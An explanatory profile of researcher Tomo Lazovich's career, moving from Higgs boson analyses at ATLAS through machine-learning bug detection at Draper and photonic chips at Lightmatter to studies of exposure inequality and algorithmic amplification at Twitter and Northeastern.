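# Tomo Lazovich: career and research, from particle physics to AI governance

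## Physics at Harvard, then machine learning at Draper and Lightmatter

Tomo Lazovich is a researcher in AI governance who began as a particle physicist and then spent several years as a machine-learning engineer. In an interview for the Brown Data Science Institute's *Faces of DSI*, Lazovich called their career a "winding path". They studied physics at Harvard in the class of 2011 and earned a doctorate there in 2016. They next worked on software for finding bugs at Draper, a not-for-profit engineering company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and moved in 2018 to Lightmatter, a Boston startup designing computer chips that calculate with light. Around 2021 they joined Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (the META team, unrelated to the company Meta), then left in the upheaval after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. By September 2023 they were a senior research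 scientist at Northeastern University. They also studied for a law degree at night while working. They now teach AI governance and policy at Brown University.

Machine learning, the skill that connects most of these jobs, means building software by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing each rule by hand. To block junk mail, a programmer could write a list of forbidden words. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until it sorts them the same way. Mistakes in the examples therefore tend to end up in the model.

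A recommender system is the set of models and rules that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. In the Institute for Experiential AI's *How do the World's Most Popular Algorithms Lead to Bias?* (2023), a profile from Lazovich's time at Northeastern, they pointed out that human moderators, search histories and users' own behaviour also shape a social media feed, and objected to the common picture of one "master algorithm" behind it. They also argued that much of responsible AI, the practice of finding and reducing the harms that automated systems do to people, is ordinary good engineering, such as asking the right question, knowing what is in a dataset and checking that a test measures what the builders want.

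### Muons and Higgs bosons

Lazovich started research in the summer after their first year at Harvard, when they met the physicist Melissa Franklin. *Lab Rat of the Week*, Rodrik's April 2011 profile in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, describes the senior thesis that came out of this work. It was about muons, which are particles like electrons but heavier. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, produce muons, but cosmic rays do too, and those muons contaminate the data. Lazovich was writing software to separate the two kinds. They were also taking a secondary field in computer science and had helped teach CS50, Harvard's introductory programming course.

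According to the Harvard Laboratory for Particle Physics and Cosmology's *Theses* page, Franklin advised Lazovich's doctoral thesis, which covered two subjects studied with ATLAS, one of the Large Hadron Collider's big detectors. The first was the observation of the Higgs boson through its decay into two W bosons, and the second was a search for pairs of Higgs bosons decaying into four bottom quarks.

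Physicists predicted the Higgs boson as part of their explanation of how the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, get their mass. Physicists on ATLAS and a second experiment, CMS, discovered it in 2012. It decays almost immediately, so they have to infer its presence from the particles it leaves behind. The discovery combined several kinds of decay, and each still needed to be studied separately. The decay into W bosons should account for about 22% of cases. Physicists write it WW*, where the asterisk means that one W boson is lighter than normal, because a Higgs boson is too light to produce two of full mass.

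The ATLAS Collaboration (2014), in *Observation and measurement of Higgs boson decays to $WW^*$*, looked for collisions in which each W boson had turned into a neutrino and a charged lepton, meaning an electron or a muon. Such a collision leaves two leptons of opposite charge in the detector, plus an imbalance in momentum where the neutrinos escaped. Plenty of other processes leave much the same traces. These are the background, and the analysis consisted largely of finding ways to reduce it or estimate it:

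- The most common source of lepton pairs nearly always yields two leptons of the same kind, so the physicists analysed events with one electron and one muon separately.
- Top quarks also produce lepton pairs, usually with jets (sprays of particles) alongside. The physicists threw out events with a jet that looked like the product of a bottom quark, and sorted the rest by number of jets.
- W bosons can appear in pairs without any Higgs boson. The Higgs boson has no spin, which tends to send its two leptons off in similar directions, and the physicists used this to favour the signal.

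For events with two or more jets, they also used a boosted decision tree, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules into a single score. They then used a statistical fit across all the categories to estimate how much signal the data contained above the background.

The excess came to 6.1 standard deviations, where theory predicted 5.8. Standard deviations here measure the size of the excess relative to chance fluctuations. If there were no signal, an excess of at least 6.1 would occur about 5 times in 10 billion. This is not the probability that the Higgs boson is absent. The measured rate was 1.09 times the predicted one, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.2, so it agreed with theory. Better analysis had raised the expected significance to 5.8, from 3.7 in an earlier treatment of the same collisions.

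The search for pairs of Higgs bosons had a different outcome. Theory predicts that collisions will very rarely make two Higgs bosons at once, and several proposed extensions of the theory would make such pairs more common. This half of the thesis most likely drew on *Search for pair production of Higgs bosons* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016), which used collisions recorded in 2015. The team looked for four jets from bottom quarks that formed two pairs, each with a mass close to that of a Higgs boson. At energies high enough for the jets in each pair to merge, they looked for two wide jets instead. Most of the background came from ordinary collisions that produce several jets. Simulations of these are unreliable, so the team estimated their number from real events in which only two jets looked like bottom quarks.

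They found no excess. They set an upper limit of 1.22 picobarns on the production rate of pairs that decay in this way and don't come from a new heavy particle. Picobarns measure how likely a collision is to produce a particular outcome. The predicted rate was about 0.011 picobarns, roughly a hundred times lower than the limit. The search could therefore rule out theories that predict a far higher rate, but it was not nearly sensitive enough to test the standard prediction.

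Lazovich was one of many contributors to these results. ATLAS has thousands of members and publishes under a collective name, and its papers do not divide the credit among them. The physicist Neubauer describes his own group's contribution to the 6.1 figure and notes that one of his students won a 2014 award for thesis work on the same observation. *Observation of the Higgs boson and measurement of its properties*, a 2016 doctoral thesis from the University of Siegen, reports the same figure. The training probably matters more to Lazovich's later career than the credit. In the Brown interview, Lazovich said they first developed their skills in data science and machine learning on the collider's huge datasets.

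### Finding and repairing bugs at Draper

Draper hired Lazovich to apply those skills in a military research program. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Tomo Lazovich*, Lazovich built models there to find and repair bugs in source code. Mining and Understanding Software Enclaves (MUSE), a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funded the work. Draper's final report (2019) dates the project from October 2014 to December 2018 and gives its aim as automatically classifying and repairing vulnerabilities, the bugs that attackers can exploit.

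*Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (Harer, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared models that used source code with models that used information a compiler extracts when it turns the code into a runnable program, such as a map of the paths the program can take. Lazovich was the last of the paper's sixteen authors. On the same set of functions (self-contained blocks of a program), the models that used source code did better, and combining the two kinds of information worked slightly better still.

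*Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning* (Russell, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which lists Lazovich fourth of eight authors, used far more data. The team collected over 12 million C and C++ functions from Debian Linux, GitHub and Juliet, a suite of artificial examples with known flaws. Programmers often copy code, and a model can score well through memorization if the same function appears in both the training and test data. The team therefore applied a strict filter for duplicates and near-duplicates, which left about 1.29 million functions.

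Labeling the data was harder, because nobody knew which of the real functions were vulnerable. Running code on many different inputs can expose flaws, but doing this for about 400 functions had taken nearly a day. The team instead used three static analyzers, which check code against fixed rules without running it. Security researchers reviewed the tools' 390 types of warning and judged that 149 indicated a likely vulnerability.

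The detector worked in steps:

1. A program reduced each function to a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of only 156, so that, for instance, every variable name became the same token.
2. A neural network scanned the sequence nine tokens at a time with 512 filters, each tuned during training to a different pattern, and kept each filter's strongest response.
3. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, used those 512 numbers to classify the function as vulnerable or not.

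On real code, this method reached an F1 score of 0.566, compared with 0.498 for a simpler model that ignored token order. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the vulnerable functions and raises few false alarms. On Juliet, the network alone scored 0.840, compared with 0.450 for Clang, the best of the three analyzers.

The high Juliet score needs careful interpretation because the examples are uniform in style, and even the model that ignored word order reached 0.786 on them. On real code, the "correct" answers were warnings from three existing analyzers, so the score measures how well the model reproduced those warnings and gives little indication of how many unknown flaws it would find. Russell and colleagues put better labels first among the improvements they wanted.

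Later work with the same data suggests the same. In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, which reuses the Draper paper's title, Seas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) reported higher precision than Draper on buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. However, their figure comes from Juliet and Draper's from real packages, so the two are not directly comparable. When they tested a Juliet-trained network on 41 real functions, some buggy and some corrected, it picked out four.

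Repair is harder than detection. The usual method treats it as translation, from flawed code into correct code, and needs many matched pairs of the two, which are scarce. Harer, Ozdemir and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Repair Software Vulnerabilities with Generative Adversarial Networks*, with Lazovich third of seven authors, tried to do without the pairs. A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. Here a generator G rewrites a flawed function x, and a discriminator D gives a number to any piece of code it receives. Training pushes D to make the following gap as large as possible, and G to make it small:

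E[D(y)] − E[D(G(x))]

In this expression, y is a real correct function and E means the average over many examples. If G succeeds, D cannot distinguish rewritten code from code that was originally correct.

The generator could satisfy D by producing correct code unrelated to the function it was supposed to fix. To prevent this, the team added one of two penalties, either for altering code that was already correct or for changing how often each token appears. In a toy experiment on sorting shuffled numbers without a penalty, 96.9% of the outputs were in ascending order, but only 82.8% were the correct answer for the input. With the penalty on token counts, the share of correct answers rose to 99.3%.

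For code, the team used 117,738 artificial functions and scored repairs by BLEU, which measures out of 100 how closely a text overlaps with reference answers. The best version scored 90.3, against 96.4 for a conventional model trained on matched pairs. The best score was 81.5 when the researchers ensured that no flawed function had its repair in the training data, a step that also halved the data. This is respectable for a method that needs no pairs, but a repair can differ from the reference by a single token and still leave the bug in place. *Neural Transfer Learning for Repairing Security Vulnerabilities in C Code* (2021) also notes that the evaluation used synthetic vulnerabilities.

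All these scores predate large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Programmers now use these models to find and fix bugs. The order of authors suggests that Lazovich had a substantial role but doesn't show what it was. Draper's final report appeared after Lazovich had left and does not list them among its eleven authors.

### Computing with light at Lightmatter

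Lazovich's job at Draper fell between their 2016 doctorate and some point in 2018. The detection paper of February 2018 lists them at Draper, and the October 2018 version of the repair paper lists them at Lightmatter, with a note that they had done the work at Draper. The Northeastern profile mentions three years at a fast-growing startup before Twitter, which puts their departure from Lightmatter at around 2021.

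According to Lightmatter, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company in 2017. Lazovich led its machine-learning team, whose task, according to the Knight biography, was to adapt algorithms to hybrid digital and analog hardware. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A photonic chip can do this with interferometers, which split a beam of light and recombine it so that the waves reinforce or cancel each other. Engineers set the interferometers to represent one matrix, and the light that passes through comes out multiplied by that matrix, quickly and with little energy.

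An analog optical chip is less precise than a digital one. A digital chip represents numbers with signals that count only as 0 or 1, so a small disturbance usually changes nothing. In an analog chip, the strength of the light represents the number, so heat, tiny manufacturing flaws and sensor noise all shift the answer, and no later step corrects the error. An early experiment, described in a profile of the company's co-founder Nicholas Harris by Innovators Under 35, gives some idea of the lost accuracy. A circuit of 56 interferometers recognised about three quarters of 180 spoken vowels, while a conventional computer got more than 90% right.

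Algorithms need adapting for analog hardware because engineers normally train neural networks with near-exact arithmetic. On analog hardware, each layer of the network passes small errors to the next, and these can add up to a wrong answer. Engineers can add similar noise during training so the network learns to tolerate it, or they can leave the sensitive steps to digital circuits. Public sources give little detail on which methods Lazovich's team used, but the patents give an outline. Patent Leaderboard's *Tomo Lazovich* page for 2021 includes a patent on "hybrid analog-digital matrix processors", and its 2022 page adds one on training programs built from matrix operations. Both name several Lightmatter colleagues as co-inventors. Lazovich left well before the technology matured. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* dates the *Nature* paper that showed its photonic processors running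 state-of-the-art neural networks to April 2025.

Lazovich had changed direction long before then. In the Northeastern profile, they said this was because they were no longer "interested in only working on technical problems" and wanted to understand how the things they built were affecting people.

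## Measuring unequal exposure with Twitter's own data

At Twitter, studying how algorithms affect people became Lazovich's full-time job. The META team was made up of engineers, researchers and data scientists, and Twitter said its task was to assess unintentional harms in the company's algorithms and help decide which to tackle first. According to Gizmodo (2022), the team formed in 2021 under Rumman Chowdhury. Twitter stopped using an automatic image-cropping algorithm after the team found evidence of racial bias in it. Luca Belli, a mathematician, co-founded the team and was its research lead, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Luca Belli* page.

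Lazovich was a senior machine learning researcher on the team. No public source gives their exact starting date, but the main paper they led there appeared in February 2022 and uses data from August 2021.

*Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022), which the journal *Patterns* later published, addressed the difficulty of measuring fairness without demographic data. Most fairness measures compare demographic groups, for example by checking whether a model makes more mistakes about one race than another. To do this, a company has to know each user's race. Platforms often choose not to collect such information, for legal or privacy reasons, and guessing it introduces errors and ethical problems.

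The usual measures also apply to only one model at a time. Twitter's recommender system had dozens of parts that fed into one another, so checking each model separately would not show how the whole system treated people.

Lazovich and colleagues therefore measured the final outcome, exposure, which is how much other users see an author's posts. Exposure matters to people who use a platform to find work, sell things or organize a movement. The team treated it like income and used economists' measures of income inequality within a country. These measures don't require demographic data.

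### Seven measures of inequality

The best known of them is the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. It compares the gaps between pairs of people with the average amount per person:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| ÷ (2K Σᵢ Vᵢ)

Here K is the number of authors and Vᵢ is the number of impressions author i received. Twitter logged an impression when at least half of a post was visible on a reader's screen for at least half a second.

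Suppose five authors receive 0, 0, 1, 4 and 95 impressions. The gaps between the ten possible pairs of authors add up to 388. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 776. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100, or 1,000, which gives a Gini index of 0.776. The highest possible value for five authors is 0.8, when one of them has all the impressions. With millions of authors, the maximum is almost exactly 1.

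The team compared the Gini index with six other measures on eight criteria. Four were mathematical. A measure should mean the same thing for populations of different sizes, let the user focus on different parts of the distribution, stay the same if every count is multiplied by the same number, and be easy to calculate from its values for subgroups. The other four were more practical. Results should describe actual groups of people, make sense to non-experts, change little from one sample of authors to another, and differ clearly when distributions differ. The table gives the ratings on the last three criteria.

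| Measure | What it calculates | Easy to understand | Stable | Separates distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Gaps between pairs of authors, relative to the average | Low | High | Medium |
| Atkinson index | Overall inequality, with an adjustable weight on the authors who have least | Low | High | Medium |
| Top X% share | Percentage of all impressions that go to the top X% of authors | High | High | High |
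| Percentile ratio | For example, the count at the 90th percentile divided by the count at the 10th | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Share ratio | For example, the top 20%'s total divided by the bottom 20%'s | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Equivalent to top X% | Size of the bottom group that together has as much as the top X% | Medium | High | Low |
| Percentage of equal share | Point at which the authors above and below it have half the total each | High | High | Low |

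The top X% share did best, failing only the subgroup criterion, because an author in the top 1% of one subgroup may rank near the bottom of the whole population. A change in this share is also much easier to explain to a product manager than a change in the Gini index from 0.96 to 0.97.

The Atkinson index was designed to address the complaint that the Gini index gives too little weight to people at the bottom. Raising its parameter, ε, gives them more weight. With ε at 0.5, the value the team used, the five authors in the example have an Atkinson index of about 0.68. Raising ε also increases the index, so results are comparable only if they use the same ε.

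### What the Twitter data showed

The team counted responses to posts written in August 2021. They included every author who had at least one follower and at least one post that Twitter had selected for display on a timeline, even if nobody responded to it, for a total of over 100 million authors. Besides impressions, they counted likes, retweets (sharing a post with one's own followers), replies, clicks on the author's profile, and quote tweets, which are retweets with a comment added.

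All of these were extremely concentrated, with a Gini index above 0.95 for every type of response and more than 70% of the total always going to the top 1% of authors. In a summary of the paper under the same title, Lazovich (2022) reported that the top 1% received almost 80% of impressions and almost 90% of quote tweets. They noted that responses requiring more effort from the reader were generally more concentrated. This pattern is only rough, since profile clicks were the least concentrated of all, even though clicking on a profile takes more effort than seeing a tweet.

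The two ratio measures could be calculated only for impressions. At least a fifth of authors received no likes, retweets, replies, quote tweets or profile clicks, so calculating the ratios for these would have meant dividing by zero.

The team then separated impressions by why Twitter had shown the post. In-network posts are by authors the reader follows, and all others are out-of-network. Twitter might show an out-of-network post because someone the reader follows had liked it, or because an algorithm had inferred shared interests from the follow graph, the record of who follows whom. The top 1% of authors received about 77% of in-network impressions, but close to 99% of impressions for some kinds of out-of-network post.

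The researchers suggested a possible explanation: each new follower adds one potential in-network reader but can also carry the author's posts to all of that follower's own followers, so out-of-network exposure can grow faster than the follower count. To check this, they grouped authors by number of followers and calculated the Gini index within each group. Among authors with few followers, only a few reached strangers, and out-of-network impressions were much more unequal than in-network ones. The difference almost disappeared among authors with the most followers.

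This does not prove that the recommendation algorithm caused the inequality, because the team observed one running system and did not compare it with the same authors and readers under a different algorithm. Authors with large followings would get most of the attention under almost any system, and authors also differ in how often they post and how interesting their posts are. The out-of-network figures are also hard to interpret because the team recorded a zero for every author who received no impressions of a given kind. A kind of recommendation that Twitter used rarely would therefore leave most authors at zero and look concentrated even if it chose posts at random. Lazovich and colleagues left it to future work to separate the algorithm's influence from that of the follow graph. Their measures are better suited to finding parts of a system that deserve investigation than to identifying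 what caused the inequality.

### Abusive posts and random rankings

Another of Lazovich's studies at Twitter did include an experiment. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) used a month of impression data from November 2021 to study posts that were unpleasant but broke no rules, such as insults and targeted cursing. They first described who saw these posts, finding that exposure varied a great deal and that more active users saw more of them, both in total and as a proportion of everything they viewed.

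The experimental part examined timelines ranked by an algorithm. Marginally abusive posts made up a slightly smaller proportion of impressions for users who had these timelines, but these users tended to view more posts overall and so saw more abusive ones in total. In an invented example, a person who views 1,000 posts, 2% of them abusive, sees 20 abusive posts, while a person who views 1,500 at a rate of 1.8% sees 27. Whether ranking reduced harm therefore depends on whether the harm comes from the proportion or the total. A company that reported only the proportion could truthfully claim an improvement even though its users saw more abuse.

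The other study, *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022, with Lazovich third of five authors), began with the observation that random ordering can increase inequality of exposure in practice. Researchers often treat it as the most equal option. The inequality can grow because large platforms recommend in two stages. A fast method first picks a small set of candidates for each reader, and a model that needs more computation then ranks only those candidates. Randomizing the second stage doesn't correct for authors who appear in too many candidate sets.

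They illustrated this with ten readers and ten authors, A to J. Each reader has four candidates and looks only at the one in first place. Ranking by relevance puts each author first for exactly one reader, so every author gets one impression. Author J is a candidate for all ten readers, but usually ranks last. If the order is random, J has a one in four chance with each reader and can expect 2.5 impressions. Three authors can still expect one each, and the remaining six only 0.75. Random ordering therefore raises the Gini index of expected impressions from 0 to 0.195. Something similar can happen on a real platform when it fills short candidate lists with popular posts that are not especially relevant to the reader.

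Bower and colleagues proposed a correction at the ranking stage. Each candidate gets a weight:

α exp(βr) + 1 ÷ (W + α)

In this formula, r is the candidate's estimated relevance and W is the number of candidate sets that contain it. The program draws a candidate for first place at random, in proportion to the weights, then draws the second from the remaining candidates, and so on. The settings α and β control the balance between the two terms. When α is large, the first term dominates and the order is close to a ranking by relevance. When α is near zero, the second term dominates and favours candidates that appear in few sets.

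The researchers tested this on simulated data with 2,000 readers and 1,000 items, ten of which had low relevance but a high chance of becoming candidates. Under random ordering, the top 1% of items received more than 20% of views. An existing method that mixes relevance with randomness reduced this share to 6% at best, and the new method reduced it to 2%. They also used a public dataset of German loan applicants, which researchers often adapt for ranking experiments. On that data, the existing methods could not reduce the share below 12%, while the new one reduced it to less than 3% with recommendations of the same quality.

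These gains come from simulations that the team designed to contain the problem, and the team didn't report how serious it was on Twitter. The method also depends on knowing how often each item becomes a candidate, which changes constantly on a live platform. The toy example still refutes the general assumption that random ordering is the most equal.

### Whether equal exposure is fair

An obvious objection to this work is that equal exposure is not the same as fairness. Readers choose whom to follow, and some posts are more useful or entertaining than others. A platform could reduce its Gini index by showing people more spam. Bower and colleagues acknowledged that treating concentrated exposure as inherently unfair was a normative assumption. They also showed that perfect equality is generally impossible. For example, an author who is a candidate for only one reader can never get more than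 one impression from a single round of recommendations. Lazovich and colleagues had made a narrower claim for their measures, which they regarded as a supplement to comparisons between demographic groups.

Measures of inequality across a whole population are most useful as a supplement to group fairness measures if the two improve together. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) examined whether they do. Lazovich was the second of four authors and did the work at Northeastern. The team first showed that improving one measure does not mathematically guarantee an improvement in the other. They imagined six people in two groups, with a Gini index of 0.25 and a gap between the groups' averages. If the richest and poorest people swap places, the gap can vanish while the Gini index stays the same. If people share only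 with members of their own group, the Gini index falls to 0.21 but the gap remains.

Northeastern researchers had access to a panel of Twitter users matched to US voter records, which list or estimate characteristics such as age, gender and race. Ghosh and colleagues then studied real accounts from this panel, selecting about 174,600 users who had posted in every month of 2021, with 269 million posts between them. They could not see impressions, so they added up likes and retweets. For each day, they calculated the inequality among all authors and the differences between demographic groups, and checked whether the two rose and fell together.

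The two measures mostly moved together. Using the average difference between groups, their rank correlation reached 0.61 for single characteristics such as race or age, and 0.78 for combinations of two characteristics. A rank correlation is 1 when two series always move in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Correlations with the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups were weaker, and the team found no significant relationship for political affiliation alone.

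This is encouraging for a company without demographic data, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A single viral post raises both that day's top 1% share and the average for its author's group, so the two measures could move together without any change in how the algorithm treats people. Ghosh and colleagues described their results as correlational and called for experiments. A platform that relied on the Gini index alone could miss a group that was doing badly.

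In an outside audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) recruited volunteers who installed a browser extension that recorded what Twitter showed them. For 463 participants in March and early April 2023, the researchers compared the posts published by accounts the participants followed with the posts that appeared on screen. The average Gini index was 0.72 for published posts and 0.83 for displayed posts, an increase the researchers put at 14%.

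Yet the same audit found that small accounts benefited. Followed accounts with fewer than 576 followers had about twice the share of posts in timelines that they had among all available posts. Accounts with more than 110,000 followers had a share about 10% smaller in timelines than among available posts. Accounts that rarely posted gained even more than small ones.

These results are compatible because a timeline has room for only a fraction of the available posts. Many followed accounts therefore don't appear at all, which raises the Gini index even if the posts that do appear come disproportionately from small accounts. Some of the 14% may reflect the lack of space more than how the recommender ranks posts. The volunteers were also self-selected desktop users and did not represent Twitter's users as a whole. Even so, the audit illustrates why one number is not enough, since someone who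 saw only the Gini index would conclude that the recommender was hurting small accounts.

### How the platform has changed

The 2021 figures describe a system that has since changed a great deal, and Musk's takeover altered who received attention. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used feeds collected after the sale but before Twitter became X in 2023, and found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in algorithmic feeds than in feeds that showed the newest posts first. The researchers suggested that this was possibly because those accounts posted more agitating content and got attention from Musk, the most central account in the network, and not necessarily because of their politics.

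More recently, X has begun building Grok, its large language model, into its recommender system. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested what could happen when such models choose posts. They used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their demographic characteristics in a survey. Three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, repeatedly selected 10 posts out of 100. The researchers varied the instructions, for instance asking for popular or controversial posts, and how much information the models received about each post and its author.

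Even when given only the text, the models disproportionately selected long, negative and opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. Older people write more of these, and authors aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points. All three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Adding authors' demographic characteristics to likes and follower counts made little further difference.

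The models also favoured authors who were already popular. Given only text, they picked authors with an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. Adding likes and retweets to the input raised the average to about 116,000. A few huge accounts strongly affect these averages, but the direction matches the "rich get richer" pattern that Lazovich described in 2022.

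The experiment did not include Grok or X's actual system, and one of the three models, GPT-4o Mini, dates from 2024. But it does show that the problem Lazovich worked on remains, since a recommender given no information about its users' demographics can still treat demographic groups unequally.

### The end of the META team

Lazovich and colleagues planned to build their measures into Twitter's product development, including its A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature on different users. In June 2022, Lazovich wrote that the team was exploring how to do this. There is no public evidence that they did so before Musk completed his purchase of the company that October.

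Six former employees told *Wired* that the team had hurried to publish its research before the sale closed because they feared Musk would cut the team, according to Syme's summary in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*. Chowdhury, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, blamed "ideology and misunderstanding" for the idea that ethics teams did political work rather than science.

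The cuts began on November 3, about a week after Musk took over. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* that Yoel Roth, the company's head of safety and integrity, had confirmed the loss of about half of its 7,500 staff. Capelouto (2022) reported in *Elon Musk has laid off entire teams at Twitter, employees say* that, according to employees, the human rights and curation teams were among those gone. Kristian Lum, who worked with Lazovich on several of the papers, wrote that Twitter had let go "the entire META team minus one", and the remaining member quit later that month.

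None of these reports mentions Lazovich. The Institute for Experiential AI says only that Lazovich "departed" as part of the shake-up, and Lazovich has made no known public statement about the cuts. They may have been laid off with most of their colleagues, but this is unconfirmed. In the institute's profile, they said their time at Twitter was useful to their next employer because they had "seen how the sausage gets made".

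Lazovich also lost access to Twitter's data when they left. The study of abusive posts appeared in June 2023, seven months after the cuts, but it used impressions from 2021. For the 2024 study, Lazovich and their co-authors had to use public likes and retweets instead.

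## A simulation and a chatbot experiment at Northeastern

After Twitter, Lazovich became a senior research scientist on the responsible AI team at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI in Boston. No public source gives exact dates, but the job began after Musk's takeover of Twitter in October 2022 and no later than September 2023. It came before their fellowship at the Census Bureau, according to their biography there.

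In its profile of Lazovich, the Institute for Experiential AI pointed out that research at a private company has to fit the company's profit goals, whereas Lazovich could now choose topics based on how they affect people. One project, with colleagues from Northeastern's business and health schools, studied how people in areas with little access to food use Google to find it, and whether the search results are worse for Black or poor communities.

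Two of Lazovich's 2023 publications did not use Twitter's internal data. One used simulated accounts, and the other used a chatbot that any researcher could pay to query.

### What "the algorithm" includes

The simulation comes from *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, an essay by Lazovich and Kristian Lum, who was by then at the University of Chicago. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in September 2023. The essay is about algorithmic amplification, the extra reach an algorithm gives some content compared with a baseline algorithm assumed to be neutral.

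US Representatives Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski had already introduced a bill in 2021 to make companies liable if their algorithms amplified misinformation that led to offline violence. The bill exempted simple methods of ordering posts, such as newest first, which suggests that its drafters considered them neutral.

Lum and Lazovich first asked what "the algorithm" refers to. People usually mean the model that ranks posts in the main feed, but a platform also suggests accounts to follow, ranks search results and fills an "Explore" page, often with a separate model for each. Other models score posts for toxicity or sort them by topic, and the ranking models use those scores and topics. Programmers also add rules by hand, for instance to keep one author's posts from appearing many times in a row.

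All these parts affect what people see, which affects whom they follow. The main ranking model then uses the follow graph as an input, so Lum and Lazovich concluded that "the algorithm" is the whole system.

### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. With that choice, the definition becomes a ratio:

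amplification of x = impressions of x under the algorithm ÷ impressions of x under the reverse-chronological baseline

Here x is a group of authors or a type of content. A value of 1 means the algorithm makes no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubles x's reach.

The baseline depends on the follow graph, which past recommendations helped to build. For example, an author who would have 1,000 followers on an unbiased platform might have 2,000 because the platform kept suggesting her account. If each follower sees one post, the chronological baseline gives her 2,000 impressions. If the ranked feed gives her 2,400, her measured amplification is 1.2, but it is 2.4 relative to the 1,000 impressions she would have had on the unbiased platform. The calculation treats the followers she gained from the suggestions as part of a neutral starting point.

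Lum and Lazovich built a simulation to show how large this error could become. It had 100 accounts with identical tastes, a few of which the ranking favoured for no reason. Each round went as follows:

1. Every account posted a number, drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number stood for the account's interests at that moment.
2. For each reader i, the program calculated the distance to every other account's post, |vᵢ − vⱼ|, where a small distance meant a relevant post. It subtracted a boost, b, if account j was one of the favoured few.
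3. The program showed the reader the posts with the lowest results.
4. The reader followed each account shown with a probability of 5%.

Two numbers drawn this way differ by about 1.13 on average, so a boost of 1 makes a typical favoured post look almost perfectly matched to the reader.

The program ran for 50 rounds to build a follow graph. Over the next five rounds, Lum and Lazovich counted how often the favoured accounts appeared under the ranking and divided that count by how often they appeared in chronological feeds.

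| Boost during the 50 rounds of history | Boost during the five measured rounds | Measured amplification |
|---|---|---|
| None | Large | About 4 |
| 1 | Small | Below 1 |
| 1 | Very large | Barely above 1 |
| Any constant value | Same as before | About 1 |

The last row is the most important because it shows that when the bias never changed, the measure found no amplification, however strong the bias was. The second row could mislead a regulator, because accounts that still had a small advantage appeared to be discriminated against.

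A reader has about an 87% chance of ending up following an account that appears in 40 of their 50 rounds, but only about a 23% chance of following one that appears in five. The follow graph therefore becomes imbalanced in much the same way as the ranking, and dividing one by the other cancels out the imbalance.

Lum and Lazovich acknowledged that real people do not follow accounts at random and do not all have the same tastes. They kept the model simple because only a very simple world has an uncontroversial neutral baseline. The simulation also lets people discover accounts only through the biased ranking. On a real platform, people also follow friends and celebrities they already know, so the baseline should absorb only part of the past bias. The simulation proves that the error can be total, but it does not show how large the error is in practice.

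### Twitter's chronological control group

Lum and Lazovich praised *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) as the best example so far of measuring amplification on a real platform. The study used an experiment that Twitter had been running since 2016. When the company introduced ranked timelines, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological timeline and chose another 4% with ranked timelines for comparison. By 2020, the chronological group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts.

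The team measured how many people in each group saw posts from 3,634 national legislators' accounts. In six of seven countries, the ranked timeline amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. Canada had the largest gap, with ranking increasing the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found no link between party and amplification for individual politicians. This can happen because politicians in the same party may reach overlapping audiences, so a party's combined reach is not the sum of its members' individual reach.

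The control group avoids much of the problem in the simulation. Its members never had a ranked home timeline, so no model led them to follow an account by placing it at the top of their own feed. Ranking did influence which accounts the other group followed, so the comparison includes some of the effect that built up in their follow lists. The simulation differs because it derives both feeds from one shared follow graph.

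Huszár and colleagues said it would be wrong to describe the control group as free of algorithmic recommendations. Both groups received personalized account suggestions, search results, notifications and "Explore" pages. Control group users also saw what the people they followed shared, and most of those people had ranked timelines. An author who became famous through ranking could therefore gain followers in the control group too. Huszár and colleagues expected this mixing to shrink the differences between the groups, so their figures probably understate the true effect.

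The essay's criticism applies more strongly to studies that compare two feeds for the same person. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compared each user's feed with what it would have looked like at the same moment with the algorithm switched off. This shows what the ranking adds that day, but each user's follow list already reflects years of earlier recommendations.

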